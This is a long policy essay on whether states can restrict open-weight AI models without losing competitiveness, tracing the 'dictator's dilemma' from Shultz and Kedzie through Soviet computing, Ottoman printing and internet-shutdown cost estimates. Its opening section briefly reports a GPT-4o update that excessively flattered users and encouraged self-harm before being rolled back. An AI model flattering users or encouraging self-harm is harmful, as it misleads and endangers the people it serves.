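# Can States Restrict Open AI Systems Without a Decisive Loss of Competitiveness?

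## What is being asked, and what would count as a decisive cost?

Some governments shut off the internet during protests, China blocks foreign websites, and the United States has at various times required firms to get permission before selling encryption software, satellites or computer chips abroad. In 2026 officials and legislators in China and the United States also proposed limits on AI models, including models that anyone can download and run.

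A common objection is that a state that restricts open AI systems will fall behind states that do not. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) opens with the claim that policies impeding downloadable models at home would be the "greatest single potential threat" to American leadership in AI. The objection resembles an older claim, the dictator's dilemma, which holds that a ruler must choose between open communication, which brings growth, and closed communication, which brings control and decline.

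Testing the objection means asking whether a government can enforce the restriction, what the restriction costs, and whether that cost is large and lasting enough to change the country's standing. These questions are largely independent. For instance, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) warned Congress that export controls can fail because buyers find the same product in another country, and still hurt the firms that obey them. The country then bears a cost without any benefit. A state could also enforce a restriction well, bear the cost every year and keep its standing.

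### Open-weight, closed and decentralized AI

The model behind a chatbot is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the model's network acts on another, and together they determine what the model produces from a given input. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights against examples, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

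With a closed model, the developer keeps the file. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) to computers that the developer or a partner runs, and get answers. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT work like this. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file on the internet, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Examples include Llama 4, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

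People often call such models "open source", but the term usually overstates their openness, since most developers withhold the training data and code needed to recreate the model. Access to the weights is what matters for state control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the weights let people repurpose a model and that the developer's licence terms do little to prevent it. Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work even though Meta's terms explicitly prohibited military use.

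Businesses and researchers have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own servers without sending patient data to anyone. A small company can adapt a model that it could not have afforded to train. A drone can carry one on board and keep working when the network fails. A country that restricts open weights puts these benefits at risk.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because users reached the model through a central service, OpenAI could fix the problem by restoring the earlier version. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. People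 download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or passing on those copies. Hugging Face could remove the file, which would deter casual users, but anyone who had already saved it could keep running it or post it elsewhere.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compared open models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, but carriers could at least find it. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling customers where it came from. A government therefore has to act before the weights are released if it wants to stop publication, and has to reach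 people who may already hold copies if it wants to stop use.

Even then, a state can intervene at the data centres, because serving a large model to many users takes specialized chips, and most of these are in data centres whose owners the authorities can find. Decentralized AI is an attempt to do without such owners. Many people link their own computers over the internet and train or run a model together, with no single operator. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this from one company spreading a job across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In that case, a regulator can still identify the company responsible.

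Decentralized AI was still immature when Kryś and colleagues wrote. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters, roughly a twelfth the size of gpt-oss-120b, on chips on different continents, but no training network had fully eliminated central coordination. Other networks run finished models. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing AI in use, describes networks that split a single request among machines in different places. It focuses mainly on cases where those machines are in different countries and each holds only a fragment of the work.

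### What a state can restrict

A use restriction limits who inside a country may run or buy a model. In their November 2026 report, the House committees recommended barring models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Such a rule first hurts domestic users, who must pay more for a substitute or use a worse one.

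A release restriction limits whether a country's own developers may publish or export a model's weights. China's commerce ministry proposed a similar restriction on 16 October 2026, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas. They would not apply when foreign customers use the model through a website, an app or an API, and they would exempt technology that is already public. A release restriction hurts the country's own developers and reduces any influence the country gains from having foreigners build on its models.

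An input restriction limits access to the resources used to build AI, chiefly advanced chips and computing power. The United States already controlled shipments of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in third countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of these controls, issued a rule on remote access, which it presented as closing a way around the existing limits (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, a licence requirement has applied to advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A state that restricts inputs hopes its rival will bear most of the harm, though its own chip sellers lose customers too.

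Input restrictions and many release restrictions are export controls, which forbid firms to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. The US Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that the government reasonably believes are acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. Anyone who wants to send them the items specified in their entry needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

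The Chinese developer Zhipu is on the Entity List, which limits what suppliers may send it. The listing does not restrict the models Zhipu releases, and anyone can still download its newest open-weight model.

### When a cost is decisive

"Competitiveness" here covers four things: a country's output, its rate of innovation, its military strength, and its influence over the technical and legal standards that other countries adopt. A restriction may weaken a country by one of these measures and strengthen it by another. In *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that if American developers published their model weights, this could help rival states build military and intelligence systems, but could also draw other countries into using American models and following American norms. The agency also thought that more restrictive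 states might be better placed to set the terms of AI regulation, even if they innovated somewhat less. A claim that a restriction "harms competitiveness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure is meant and how much it changes.

A cost is decisive here if it is large and lasting enough to change a state's economic or military rank, and if lifting the restriction would not soon repair the damage. Many restrictions that fall well short of this test would still do more harm than good.

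The size of the cost depends on whether one industry or the whole economy bears it. Suppose a restriction cuts an industry's output by a tenth. If the industry makes up 2% of the economy, the direct loss is 0.2% of national output, which might bankrupt some firms but would barely show in the national accounts. If most other industries depend on its output, the loss spreads to them, and the total is far more than 0.2%. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which case it resembles.

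How long a loss lasts matters even more, because a cut in the growth rate compounds over time and a one-time loss of output does not. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year. If a restriction makes it 1% poorer once and leaves its growth rate alone, the economy will be 1% smaller than it would have been, both after one year and after twenty. If the restriction instead cuts growth from 3% to 2%, the economy after *t* years will be (1.02/1.03)^*t* times the size it would have been. The shortfall is about 1% after one year, 9% after ten, 18% after twenty and 32% after forty.

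The two losses are almost the same size in the first year. A study of a few days or months could measure the damage exactly without showing which kind of loss it was, and the answer to the question of decline depends entirely on the kind.

A loss of level and a loss of growth also differ in how far a government can undo them. If it lifts the restriction after twenty years, an economy that lost only level may return to its old path fairly quickly. The economy that lost growth goes back to growing at 3% but remains 18% below its old path, and it would have to grow at 4% for about another twenty years to catch up.

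A country's economic rank depends on its rivals' growth as well as its own. If a competitor starts out 10% smaller and keeps growing at 3%, a country whose growth has dropped to 2% falls behind it in about eleven years. A one-off loss of 1% would not change the order. If the competitor adopts the same restriction and suffers the same loss, the order does not change in either case. Comparing a country with its own past can be badly misleading, because an economy growing at 2% is still 49% larger after twenty years. Growth under a restriction therefore does not prove that the restriction did no economic harm.

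Those who predict decline are therefore claiming either a loss of growth or a very large loss of level, and not all of their arguments are of the right kind to support that. Brookings makes arguments about both level and growth. It argues that open models can be cheaper in the long run than paying a closed provider, which is an argument about level, because users who lose the cheaper option keep paying more. It also argues that open models help the next generation of researchers and entrepreneurs learn about AI. This is closer to an argument about growth, since a country with fewer such people may invent less every year. The effect on growth would matter much more if it were real, but it is much harder to measure. A fixed lag behind the best available models is normally a loss of level, though the loss is larger the faster AI improves.

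### Measuring the cost

Nobody can observe the economy a country would have had without its restriction, so researchers have to estimate it. One common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

Suppose a government bans a foreign AI model that half of the country's firms use. Over the next year, sales grow by 3% at the firms that used the model and by 7% at the firms that did not. The estimated effect of the ban is 3 minus 7, or minus 4 percentage points. Subtracting the other firms' growth removes the effect of events that affected both groups that year, such as a boom or a tax cut. This works if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the ban, so researchers usually check whether their growth rates matched in the years before it.

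The result is a relative effect, the gap in growth between two groups of firms, and it can differ greatly from the effect on the whole economy. Suppose every firm would have grown by 5%, and the ban only moved customers from one group to the other. If the groups are of equal size, the ban has not changed total sales, even though the estimate is minus 4. The estimate can also understate the loss. Suppose the ban slows every firm's growth from 5% to 3%, because the firms that never used the model buy from firms that did. Both groups then grow at the same rate and the estimate is zero, although every firm has lost two points of growth. Scaling an estimate from firms or provinces up to a national total is safe only with separate evidence of how the restriction affected the comparison group.

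## Why was it thought that closed states must fall behind?

In November 1985 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, went to Moscow ahead of a summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. During a talk about human rights, he read the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a prepared paper. Shultz told him that the industrial age was ending, that the economy of the future would depend on information technology, and that information flows required freedom of thought and communication. "Closed societies are going to fall behind," he concluded, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Shultz wanted more Jews to be free to leave the Soviet Union, and he hoped to show that such freedoms served Soviet interests too. Shevardnadze did not dispute the point about technology. He replied that America had millions of unemployed people, and that the Soviet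 Union had built its socialist society without American help.

In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a 1986 speech in Paris, Shultz said communist rulers faced an "agonizing choice" between allowing the freedoms that technological progress needed and falling even farther behind the West. He doubted that they really had a choice, and called China, which was then loosening controls on its economy, a "fascinating test" of whether a closed society could open.

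Walter Wriston (1992), who had run the bank Citicorp, made the same argument about the Kremlin in *The Twilight of Sovereignty*. The Kremlin would lose an essential tool of control if it let its people take part in the information revolution, and would fall behind the West if it did not. His agreement with Shultz is weak evidence because they drew on each other. Shultz's speech cites Wriston, and Wriston's book quotes Shultz. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the book came out, and Wriston wrote that history had resolved the dilemma. But he also conceded that technology was not the only cause of the revolutions in Eastern Europe, and that terror of the kind China used in Tiananmen Square might have stopped them. If so, a sufficiently brutal government could have stayed closed and in power, and we cannot learn from the events of 1989 how its economy would have fared.

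In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, US President Clinton (2000) urged Congress to normalize trade with China. His joke that China's attempt to crack down on the internet was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall" is the best-known line in this tradition. He also thought China's leaders faced a dilemma: opening their market to foreign competition risked unrest and demands for freedom, but without competition they would not attract the investment a modern economy needs.

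The joke is about whether a state can enforce a restriction, while Shultz's forecast is about how much the restriction holds the state back. The two are in tension because, if foreign information gets past the censor anyway, both engineers and dissidents can use it, and the censorship should not hold the state back much. A government could still hamper its engineers without keeping subversive information out, for example by locking up photocopiers while foreign radio broadcasts kept coming in. But someone who makes both claims has to explain why the controls would stop the useful information and let the subversive information through.

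### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A country needs modern information technology in order to grow.
2. It cannot develop or use that technology well unless its people can communicate freely.
3. Its rivals will adopt the technology.
4. A country that trails its rivals in the technology will lose economic or military standing.

If all four are true, a closed state has to open up or decline. The evidence for them was very uneven.

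To support the premise that states needed the technology, Wriston pointed out that raw materials made up about 1% of the cost of a microchip and traditional labour about 5%, while most of the rest went on design and specialized equipment. This showed how much knowledge was worth in one industry, but evidence for whole economies was still missing in the 1980s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth sped up in the later 1990s, and economists credit computers with much of the increase, which supports Wriston's premise.

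Nobody seriously doubted that rivals would adopt the technology. Shultz could already cite more than six million American homes with personal computers, and nearly three million subscribers to Minitel, a French system that linked home terminals to databases and banks by telephone. But Minitel fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because France's state telephone monopoly built it, and a government could evidently run a centralized network and still be ahead of most of the world.

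The claim that states that lag behind lose rested largely on military cases. Wriston's favourite was the Stinger, a portable missile costing thousands of dollars that Afghan guerrillas used to shoot down Soviet aircraft costing millions. During the Cold War it was reasonable to think such a lag could be dangerous. It was less clear that the lag would keep widening, as it would have to if closed states were to lose in their rate of growth and not just in their level.

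The argument depended most on its second premise, which had the least support. Shultz noted that closed regimes locked up photocopiers, and that Muscovites paid up to 300 roubles, or $450, for smuggled Western videotapes. These facts show that the controls were strict and unpopular, but they do not show that a Soviet chemist with access to foreign journals did worse chemistry for lack of foreign newspapers.

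When Shultz repeated the claim at Harvard in 1986, four specialists at a symposium that day all called it inaccurate, according to Cohen's report for the student newspaper, *More Intelligence Needed*. One of them, the mathematician Anthony Oettinger, held that control would not make Soviet science backward. He thought technology might still make the country more democratic, because its leaders would have to consult more people.

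The objection to restricting open AI has the same structure, with open models in place of open communication. Its second premise needs the same scrutiny, because a country that bars open-weight models may still have closed ones.

### Kedzie's statistics

Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral fellow at the research organization RAND, looked for evidence in data on email. The argument gets its usual name from the subtitle of his 1997 RAND study, which ended in "the Emergent Dictator's Dilemma".

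Political scientists also use the phrase "dictator's dilemma" for a different problem, which Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they reveal of what they think, so a repressive ruler cannot tell real support from pretence. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in December 1989 expecting the crowd to cheer. It jeered him, and he was dead within four days. In the paper's model, which does not involve technology or growth, a ruler who sees signs of support must either order a crackdown that may be unnecessary or risk missing a real revolt.

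Kedzie set out the method in an earlier paper, *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (1995). Kedzie counted each country's nodes (connected computers or sites) per head on each of the four main networks that could exchange email. A country with no nodes on a network scored 0, and the others scored 1 to 4 by quartile. Adding the four scores gave a total from 0 to 16. To measure democracy, Kedzie averaged the 1993–94 ratings for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organization.

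Connectivity and democracy were closely correlated. One more point of connectivity was associated with a democracy rating about 5% higher, holding income, schooling, life expectancy, ethnic make-up and population constant. Connectivity, income and population together accounted for more than half of the variation in democracy across 140 countries.

Democracy might have been causing connectivity, or wealth might have been causing both, so Kedzie tried to separate these possibilities with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Email at the time was text sent over telephone lines, so Kedzie chose literacy and telephone lines per head as instruments for connectivity. Connectivity still predicted democracy, but democracy did not predict connectivity. In a final model, which let income, democracy and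 connectivity affect one another, connectivity also predicted income. Kedzie inferred from this that governments which suppress the new technologies do so "at the peril of economic growth".

The inference does not hold up, mainly because the instruments are poor. Countries with many telephones are richer for reasons that have nothing to do with email, and literate people can read newspapers and organize political parties without it. The method therefore attributes some of the effects of wealth and education to email. The timing is also implausible, because very few people had email in 1993 and the income gaps between countries had built up over a century or more.

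Kedzie's data also didn't measure closure. A country could score 0 because its government banned email or because it was too poor to have many telephones. Comparing countries in a single year also cannot test the dilemma's prediction that a state which closes itself will lose ground over the following years. One result even points the other way, since richer countries were somewhat less democratic when connectivity was held constant. Kedzie linked this to the view that development sometimes comes at democracy's expense.

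A later study, *The Internet and Democracy*, found the same correlation for 1992 to 2002, again after controlling for region, income and social development. The additional years of data strengthen the evidence for the correlation but don't show which variable influences the other.

Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, argued that causation runs from politics to technology. In 2000, on average, 12% of the population was online in democracies and 2% in autocracies. Income explains part of this gap, but among rich countries the figures were still nearly 30% and 17%. Using data on 184 countries from 1991 to 2001, Milner found that democracies adopted the internet faster even with other factors held constant. Her explanation is that every technology creates losers, who try to block it. Autocrats stand to lose from a tool that helps their opponents organize, and they have more power than elected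 leaders to slow its spread. If Milner is right, a correlation like Kedzie's would appear even if email did not promote democracy.

Her account also weakens Shultz's hope that rulers would have to grant more freedom. An autocrat who values power above growth can knowingly accept the economic cost of staying closed. The country may fall behind, but that alone will not make the ruler open it up.

### When competition forces a society to change

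The claim that laggards lose rests on a general theory of competition between societies, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism. According to this theory, some ways of organizing a society and its technology produce more wealth and military power than others. Societies that adopt these more powerful arrangements conquer, outcompete or intimidate their neighbours, and other societies copy them to survive. Over time the less powerful arrangements become rare, even if nobody prefers the ones that replace them.

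The theory works much like natural selection and, like it, depends on certain conditions. Dafoe stresses that the scale of analysis matters. Competition may leave societies little choice across the whole world and over centuries, but a single country can have a great deal of choice over a decade or two. The pressure should also be weaker where rivals are distant or weak, where the technology gives only a small advantage, or where a country can buy or copy it later. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology partly to avoid being open to attack or coercion, so leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when competition between states is fierce.

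Japan's history shows that a closed state can go a long time without foreign pressure and then face it suddenly. Its shoguns cut off most foreign contact in the 1630s, and for more than two centuries no foreign power made Japan suffer for it. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon had to accept humiliating trade treaties. It then industrialized fast enough to defeat Russia in 1905. Isolation had left Japan dangerously weak, but because half a century of openness repaired most of the damage, the loss was grave but not clearly decisive by the definition used here.

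#### Soviet computing

Shultz and Wriston had the Soviet Union in mind. Its engineers built some impressive computers in the 1950s and 1960s. At the end of the 1960s the government decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, and for the next two decades much of the industry followed American machines several years behind. By the mid-1980s few Soviet citizens had ever used a computer.

The Soviet Union differed from the West in much more than its control of communication, so its lag is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Central planners rewarded factory managers for meeting output targets, so a manager who stopped production to try something new risked losing a bonus. When the cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the economy, rival ministries resisted it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full plan. Western governments also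 restricted sales of advanced computers and chip-making equipment to the Soviet bloc. These export controls caused some of the lag, and nobody has a good way to separate their effect from that of Soviet censorship.

Closure did not hold back every field either. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and kept up with the United States in nuclear weapons. It did well where the state could set a goal and devote vast resources to it, and badly where progress depended on many firms trying things and selling them to customers. This pattern suggests that central planning held the country back at least as much as censorship did. China's experience also supports this explanation, since it kept tight political control after 1978 but gave up much of its central planning, and grew very fast. The comparison is imperfect because China started out far poorer and had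 more room to catch up.

Some contemporaries saw that the evidence was thin. In *Computers and the Totalitarian State*, Marotta (1985) discussed an article by Rex Malik, which argued that the Soviet Union could not possibly take the lead in computing. Marotta complained that nobody could verify the article's assumptions about the Soviet economy.

#### Ottoman printing

The Ottoman Empire is a test over a longer period. In the usual telling, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, his successor renewed the ban in 1515, and the empire missed the growth of knowledge that the press brought to Europe. Muslim printers did publish very little for a long time. In 1727 İbrahim Müteferrika received permission to open the first Ottoman Turkish press, but only for non-religious books, and printing did not become common until the nineteenth century.

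A general Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. Historians have not found the text of either decree said to have imposed it, and the story comes mainly from European writers. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenians and Greeks later opened presses there too. In 1588 the sultan explicitly allowed European merchants to sell printed books in Arabic.

If the state did hold printing back, the most likely reason is the one Milner gives, that sultans relied on religious scholars for legitimacy and cheap books threatened the scholars' control of learning. But weak demand could also explain much of the delay. Few people could read, and copyists supplied manuscripts to those who could. Müteferrika's books sold slowly even with the sultan's approval. Arabic script also made printing harder, because its letters change shape with their position and so need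 far more pieces of type than the Latin alphabet.

The effect on the empire's rank is even harder to find. Ottoman armies conquered Egypt soon after the supposed second ban and besieged Vienna in 1683. The empire later lost ground for many reasons, including weak public finances and the growing strength of European states. Printing may well have contributed to that strength. If so, doing without it did harm the empire, but the harm took a century or more to show, and nobody can separate the effect of the press from everything else that changed over that time.

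### The option of partial control

Shultz and Wriston wrote as if a ruler had to choose between an open society and a closed one. By the early 2000s, researchers who looked at what governments were doing had begun to doubt this. RAND's *The Internet and Power in One-Party East Asian States* (2002) concluded that welcoming the internet did not by itself make one-party regimes more likely to fail.

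In *Dot Com for Dictators*, Kalathil (2003) described how authoritarian governments used the internet while limiting criticism. In Singapore, about 2.1 million of the 4.5 million people were online. The government offered them services from marriage notices to lists of hospitals, while the ruling party used registration rules to discourage critical websites. China's ministries ran purchasing auctions online to cut out corrupt middlemen. Chinese companies produced so much news, sport and chat in Chinese that most users had little reason to look for blocked foreign pages, and fear of punishment led many people to censor themselves. Kalathil and Taylor Boas studied eight authoritarian states in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* and found that governments could steer the internet toward their own goals.

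Kalathil thought that control was incomplete and had drawbacks. Governments had given up some power over information to get the economic benefits, and China and Malaysia tolerated more online than they did in print. Kalathil also hoped that online government would make officials more accountable. Kalathil disagreed with Shultz over whether a country had to give up most of its controls before it could benefit.

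CISAC's *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* recounts that later analyses, from around 2010, treated rulers as choosing the level of restriction that suited them best. A simple model of this choice takes *r* as the level of restriction, *B(r)* as its political benefit to the ruler and *C(r)* as its economic cost. The ruler tightens control as long as the next step brings more benefit than cost, and stops where the two are equal, at *B′(r) = C′(r)*. The original dilemma allows only two values of *r*, fully open and fully closed.

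How far a ruler restricts the internet depends on how easily the state can separate political from commercial communication. If blocking a few opposition sites leaves business traffic alone, the first restrictions bring the ruler a large benefit and do little economic harm, so the ruler chooses partial closure. If a ruler fears opposition enough, or has little to gain from trade, the best choice may be close to full closure. Kalathil's example was Cuba, which was under an American embargo and confined most internet use to tourism and exports.

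Governments can also gain politically from leaving a service open. *Corrupting the Cybercommons* argues that non-democratic regimes can co-opt social media instead of shutting it out, and so keep the economic gains without the instability. Meicen Sun has since revised the dilemma on economic grounds, arguing that internet controls can hurt some domestic industries and help others.

In these models, the harm a restriction does depends on how much useful activity it stops along with the activity the ruler fears. Blocking one foreign newspaper stops very little useful activity, while cutting off the whole internet stops card payments and deliveries as well as protest videos.

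## What do internet shutdowns cost?

Egypt cut off its internet for five days in 2011, during protests against the government. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated the loss at $90 million, and estimated that a year-long shutdown would have cost 3 to 4% of national output. Several organizations have since built methods to estimate the cost of shutdowns in any country, including blackouts, blocks on particular apps, and throttling, which slows connections until most services stop working. The estimates for the same event can differ by a factor of several hundred.

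### The Brookings formula

Most published figures go back to a formula devised by West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. For a national blackout, the formula is:

cost = GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital share × (1 + 1.54)

The digital share is the part of the economy that depends directly on the internet. West took it from Boston Consulting Group projections of 5.6% for India, 2.8% for Russia and 4.9% for the average developing country. The 1.54 is a multiplier that is meant to account for the business other firms lose when internet firms stop working. For a regional shutdown, West also multiplied by the share of the population affected, and for a mobile shutdown, by the rate of mobile subscriptions. If a government blocked only certain apps, West replaced the digital share with 0.23%, an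 estimate of what free services such as Google, Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia added to American output in 2013.

For example, Morocco's telecoms regulator began blocking calls over Skype, WhatsApp, Viber and similar services on 1 January 2016, and West counted 182 days of the block. Morocco's annual output was about $110 billion, so it produced about $55 billion in that time, and 0.23% of this is $126 million. The multiplier adds $194 million, for West's published total of $320 million, or about 0.3% of Morocco's annual output.

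Every step of this estimate is open to doubt. The 0.23% came from Americans' use of search, video, social networks and an encyclopedia, while Moroccans had lost only internet calls. The multiplier comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. West applies it to output instead of jobs, and to interruptions so short that few of those other jobs could disappear. The formula also assigns the same cost to every day, so if Morocco had kept the block for twenty years, the estimated cost would be as large a share of output in the last year as in the first, even if everyone had found another way to call.

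West applied the method to 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016 and estimated a total cost of $2.4 billion. App blocks accounted for $1.04 billion, more than any other kind of shutdown. Much of the total therefore depends on the 0.23% figure.

NetBlocks, an organization that monitors internet outages, turned the formula into an online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST). It offers only "rough estimates", in dollars, for the country, type of restriction and duration that a user enters. Its last listed update, in November 2021, used economic data for 2020. For large economies, the tool raises West's digital shares by 10% for each year since West published them.

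### Estimates from economic statistics

*The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, draws on studies of how much faster economies grow when people use more mobile data or get more phone lines. It assumes the effect also works in reverse, so that losing connectivity lowers output. It estimates that a day without the internet costs a highly connected country 1.9% of that day's output, a moderately connected one 1%, and a poorly connected one 0.4%. It puts the cost of halving connection speeds at about 0.15%.

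The studies that Deloitte used measured gains that built up over years, and nobody knows how much of those gains a country loses immediately when the internet is shut down. Deloitte therefore warned that its figures might be an upper bound for very short shutdowns. Facebook paid for the report, and the Global Network Initiative, of which Facebook was a member, published it. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* (2016) instead presented the estimate as a minimum, stating that a highly connected country would lose "at least" 1.9%.

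In *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, tried to measure how shutdowns had affected economies, using data on 92 countries from 2019 to 2022. The study first predicted shutdowns from elections, riots, earlier shutdowns and the government's technical ability to cut off the internet. It then tested whether output was lower where the model predicted a shutdown, controlling for inflation, schooling, urbanization and the share of dependants in the population.

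This method works only if the predictors affect the economy solely through shutdowns, an assumption similar to the one in Kedzie's study of email. Riots close shops whether or not the internet is working. Because the second stage does not control for riots, the estimated cost of a shutdown can include some of the damage from the riots.

The results are hard to believe. In the main model, a country with a shutdown had output per head about 15.6% lower and unemployment about 2.2 points higher than it would have had without one. Most shutdowns last days or weeks, which is too short to do that much harm. The countries that order them also tend to be poorer and less stable already, and the model probably does not fully adjust for this difference. When Tagat and colleagues used an event-study method closer to difference-in-differences, the estimated loss of output fell to 1.1%, with a 95% range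 from a 5% loss to a 3% gain. They say their figures are correlations and do not establish cause.

The Internet Society nonetheless put a version of the model into a public calculator, NetLoss. Internet Society (2025) illustrated the formula with a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021:

0.0000085 × 100 × ($10.19 trillion ÷ 365) × 10 days × 0.35 = $83 million

The first number is the estimated effect of a day's shutdown. The last is the share of that year's shutdowns that were total rather than limited to particular services. Including it makes little sense, because it lowers the estimated cost of a given blackout in years when governments blocked more apps.

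For the same GDP and duration, West's formula gives $279 billion × 5.6% × 2.54, or $39.7 billion, nearly 480 times the NetLoss figure. The Internet Society's estimates also disagree with one another. For one day in India, the text of *Net Loss* gives $67.9 million, while its appendix gives $8 billion, more than a quarter of the country's daily output. The 2025 formula implies $8.3 million.

The methods compare as follows for a one-day total shutdown in India:

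| Method | Publisher or funder | Loss as a share of that day's output |
|---|---|---|
| COST | NetBlocks | about 20% |
| West | Brookings Institution | 14% |
| Deloitte | Facebook, through the Global Network Initiative | 0.4% |
| NetLoss, 2025 version | Internet Society | 0.03% |

In June 2026 the Internet Society removed its NetLoss Calculator from its main pages. Its *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (2026) explains that such measurements matter and so need "to be as accurate as possible".

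### The totals as shares of output

The best-known annual totals come from Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Top10VPN reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and it says it opposes shutdowns. It estimates the cost of each shutdown with COST and adds up the results, which were $24.6 billion in 2022, $9.1 billion in 2023, $7.7 billion in 2024 and $19.7 billion in 2025, when it counted 212 shutdowns in 28 countries. The 2025 total is less than 0.02% of world output.

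Top10VPN does not compare its national figures with the size of each economy. Dividing them by approximate World Bank and International Monetary Fund figures for national output gives these shares:

| Country and year | Estimated cost | Share of that year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2021 | $2.8 billion | about 4% |
| Venezuela, 2025 | $1.9 billion | about 2% |
| Russia, 2022 | $21.6 billion | about 1% |
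| Iraq, 2019 | $2.3 billion | about 1% |
| Russia, 2025 | $11.9 billion | about 0.5% |
| India, 2020 | $2.8 billion | about 0.1% |

Russia's cost in 2022 came mainly from blocks on social media, which it imposed after invading Ukraine. *Russia’s social media shutdown is expensive* (Daniel, 2022) puts the cost of these blocks at $861 million by mid-March. Top10VPN's estimate of Russia's annual cost fell from $21.6 billion in 2022 to $4 billion in 2023, although the government had not lifted the blocks. Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after 365 days because it assumes that the cost shrinks as users move to other platforms. That assumption is reasonable, but Top10VPN did not measure whether the cost shrank.

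Russia's economy shrank by just over 1% in 2022. If the blocks cost 1% of output, they did about as much damage as the whole recession, to which war and severe sanctions also contributed, which suggests that the estimate is too high. The economy then grew by about 4% in 2023 with the blocks still in place, so any continuing cost was too small to prevent growth. This does not show that the blocks were harmless, because military spending drove much of the growth.

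Russia's restrictions in 2025 were harder to classify. One let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load, too little for most modern pages to work. Top10VPN estimated the cost of this restriction at $3.7 billion by treating it as a platform outage, and called the figure a high-level approximation.

### Errors in both directions

The formulas of West and NetBlocks overstate the loss when people postpone activity, because they don't account for catching up later. Someone who cannot order shoes on Tuesday may order them on Friday, and a factory can catch up on its paperwork when the connection returns. Deloitte expected this to reduce the harm of short disruptions, but to help less the longer they lasted. The formulas also count the whole digital economy as lost during a blackout, although many firms can keep some work going by phone or on local networks.

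Other errors make the estimates too low. A woman who sells home-cooked meals through WhatsApp may not appear in the national accounts, so a formula based on GDP cannot count her loss. West also left out lost taxes, lower productivity among workers elsewhere and any damage to investor confidence. After three shutdowns, a firm may open its next office in another country, and this could cost more than all the lost sales.

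Evidence on that lasting damage is scarce. Tagat and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on foreign investment, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. They also cite a World Bank survey in Myanmar, where the army shut down much of the internet after seizing power in 2021. More than a third of firms said that limited access had severely constrained their operations. The survey is better evidence of harm well beyond internet companies than a formula is. But it doesn't measure the size of the loss, and the coup disrupted banks, transport and trade at the same time.

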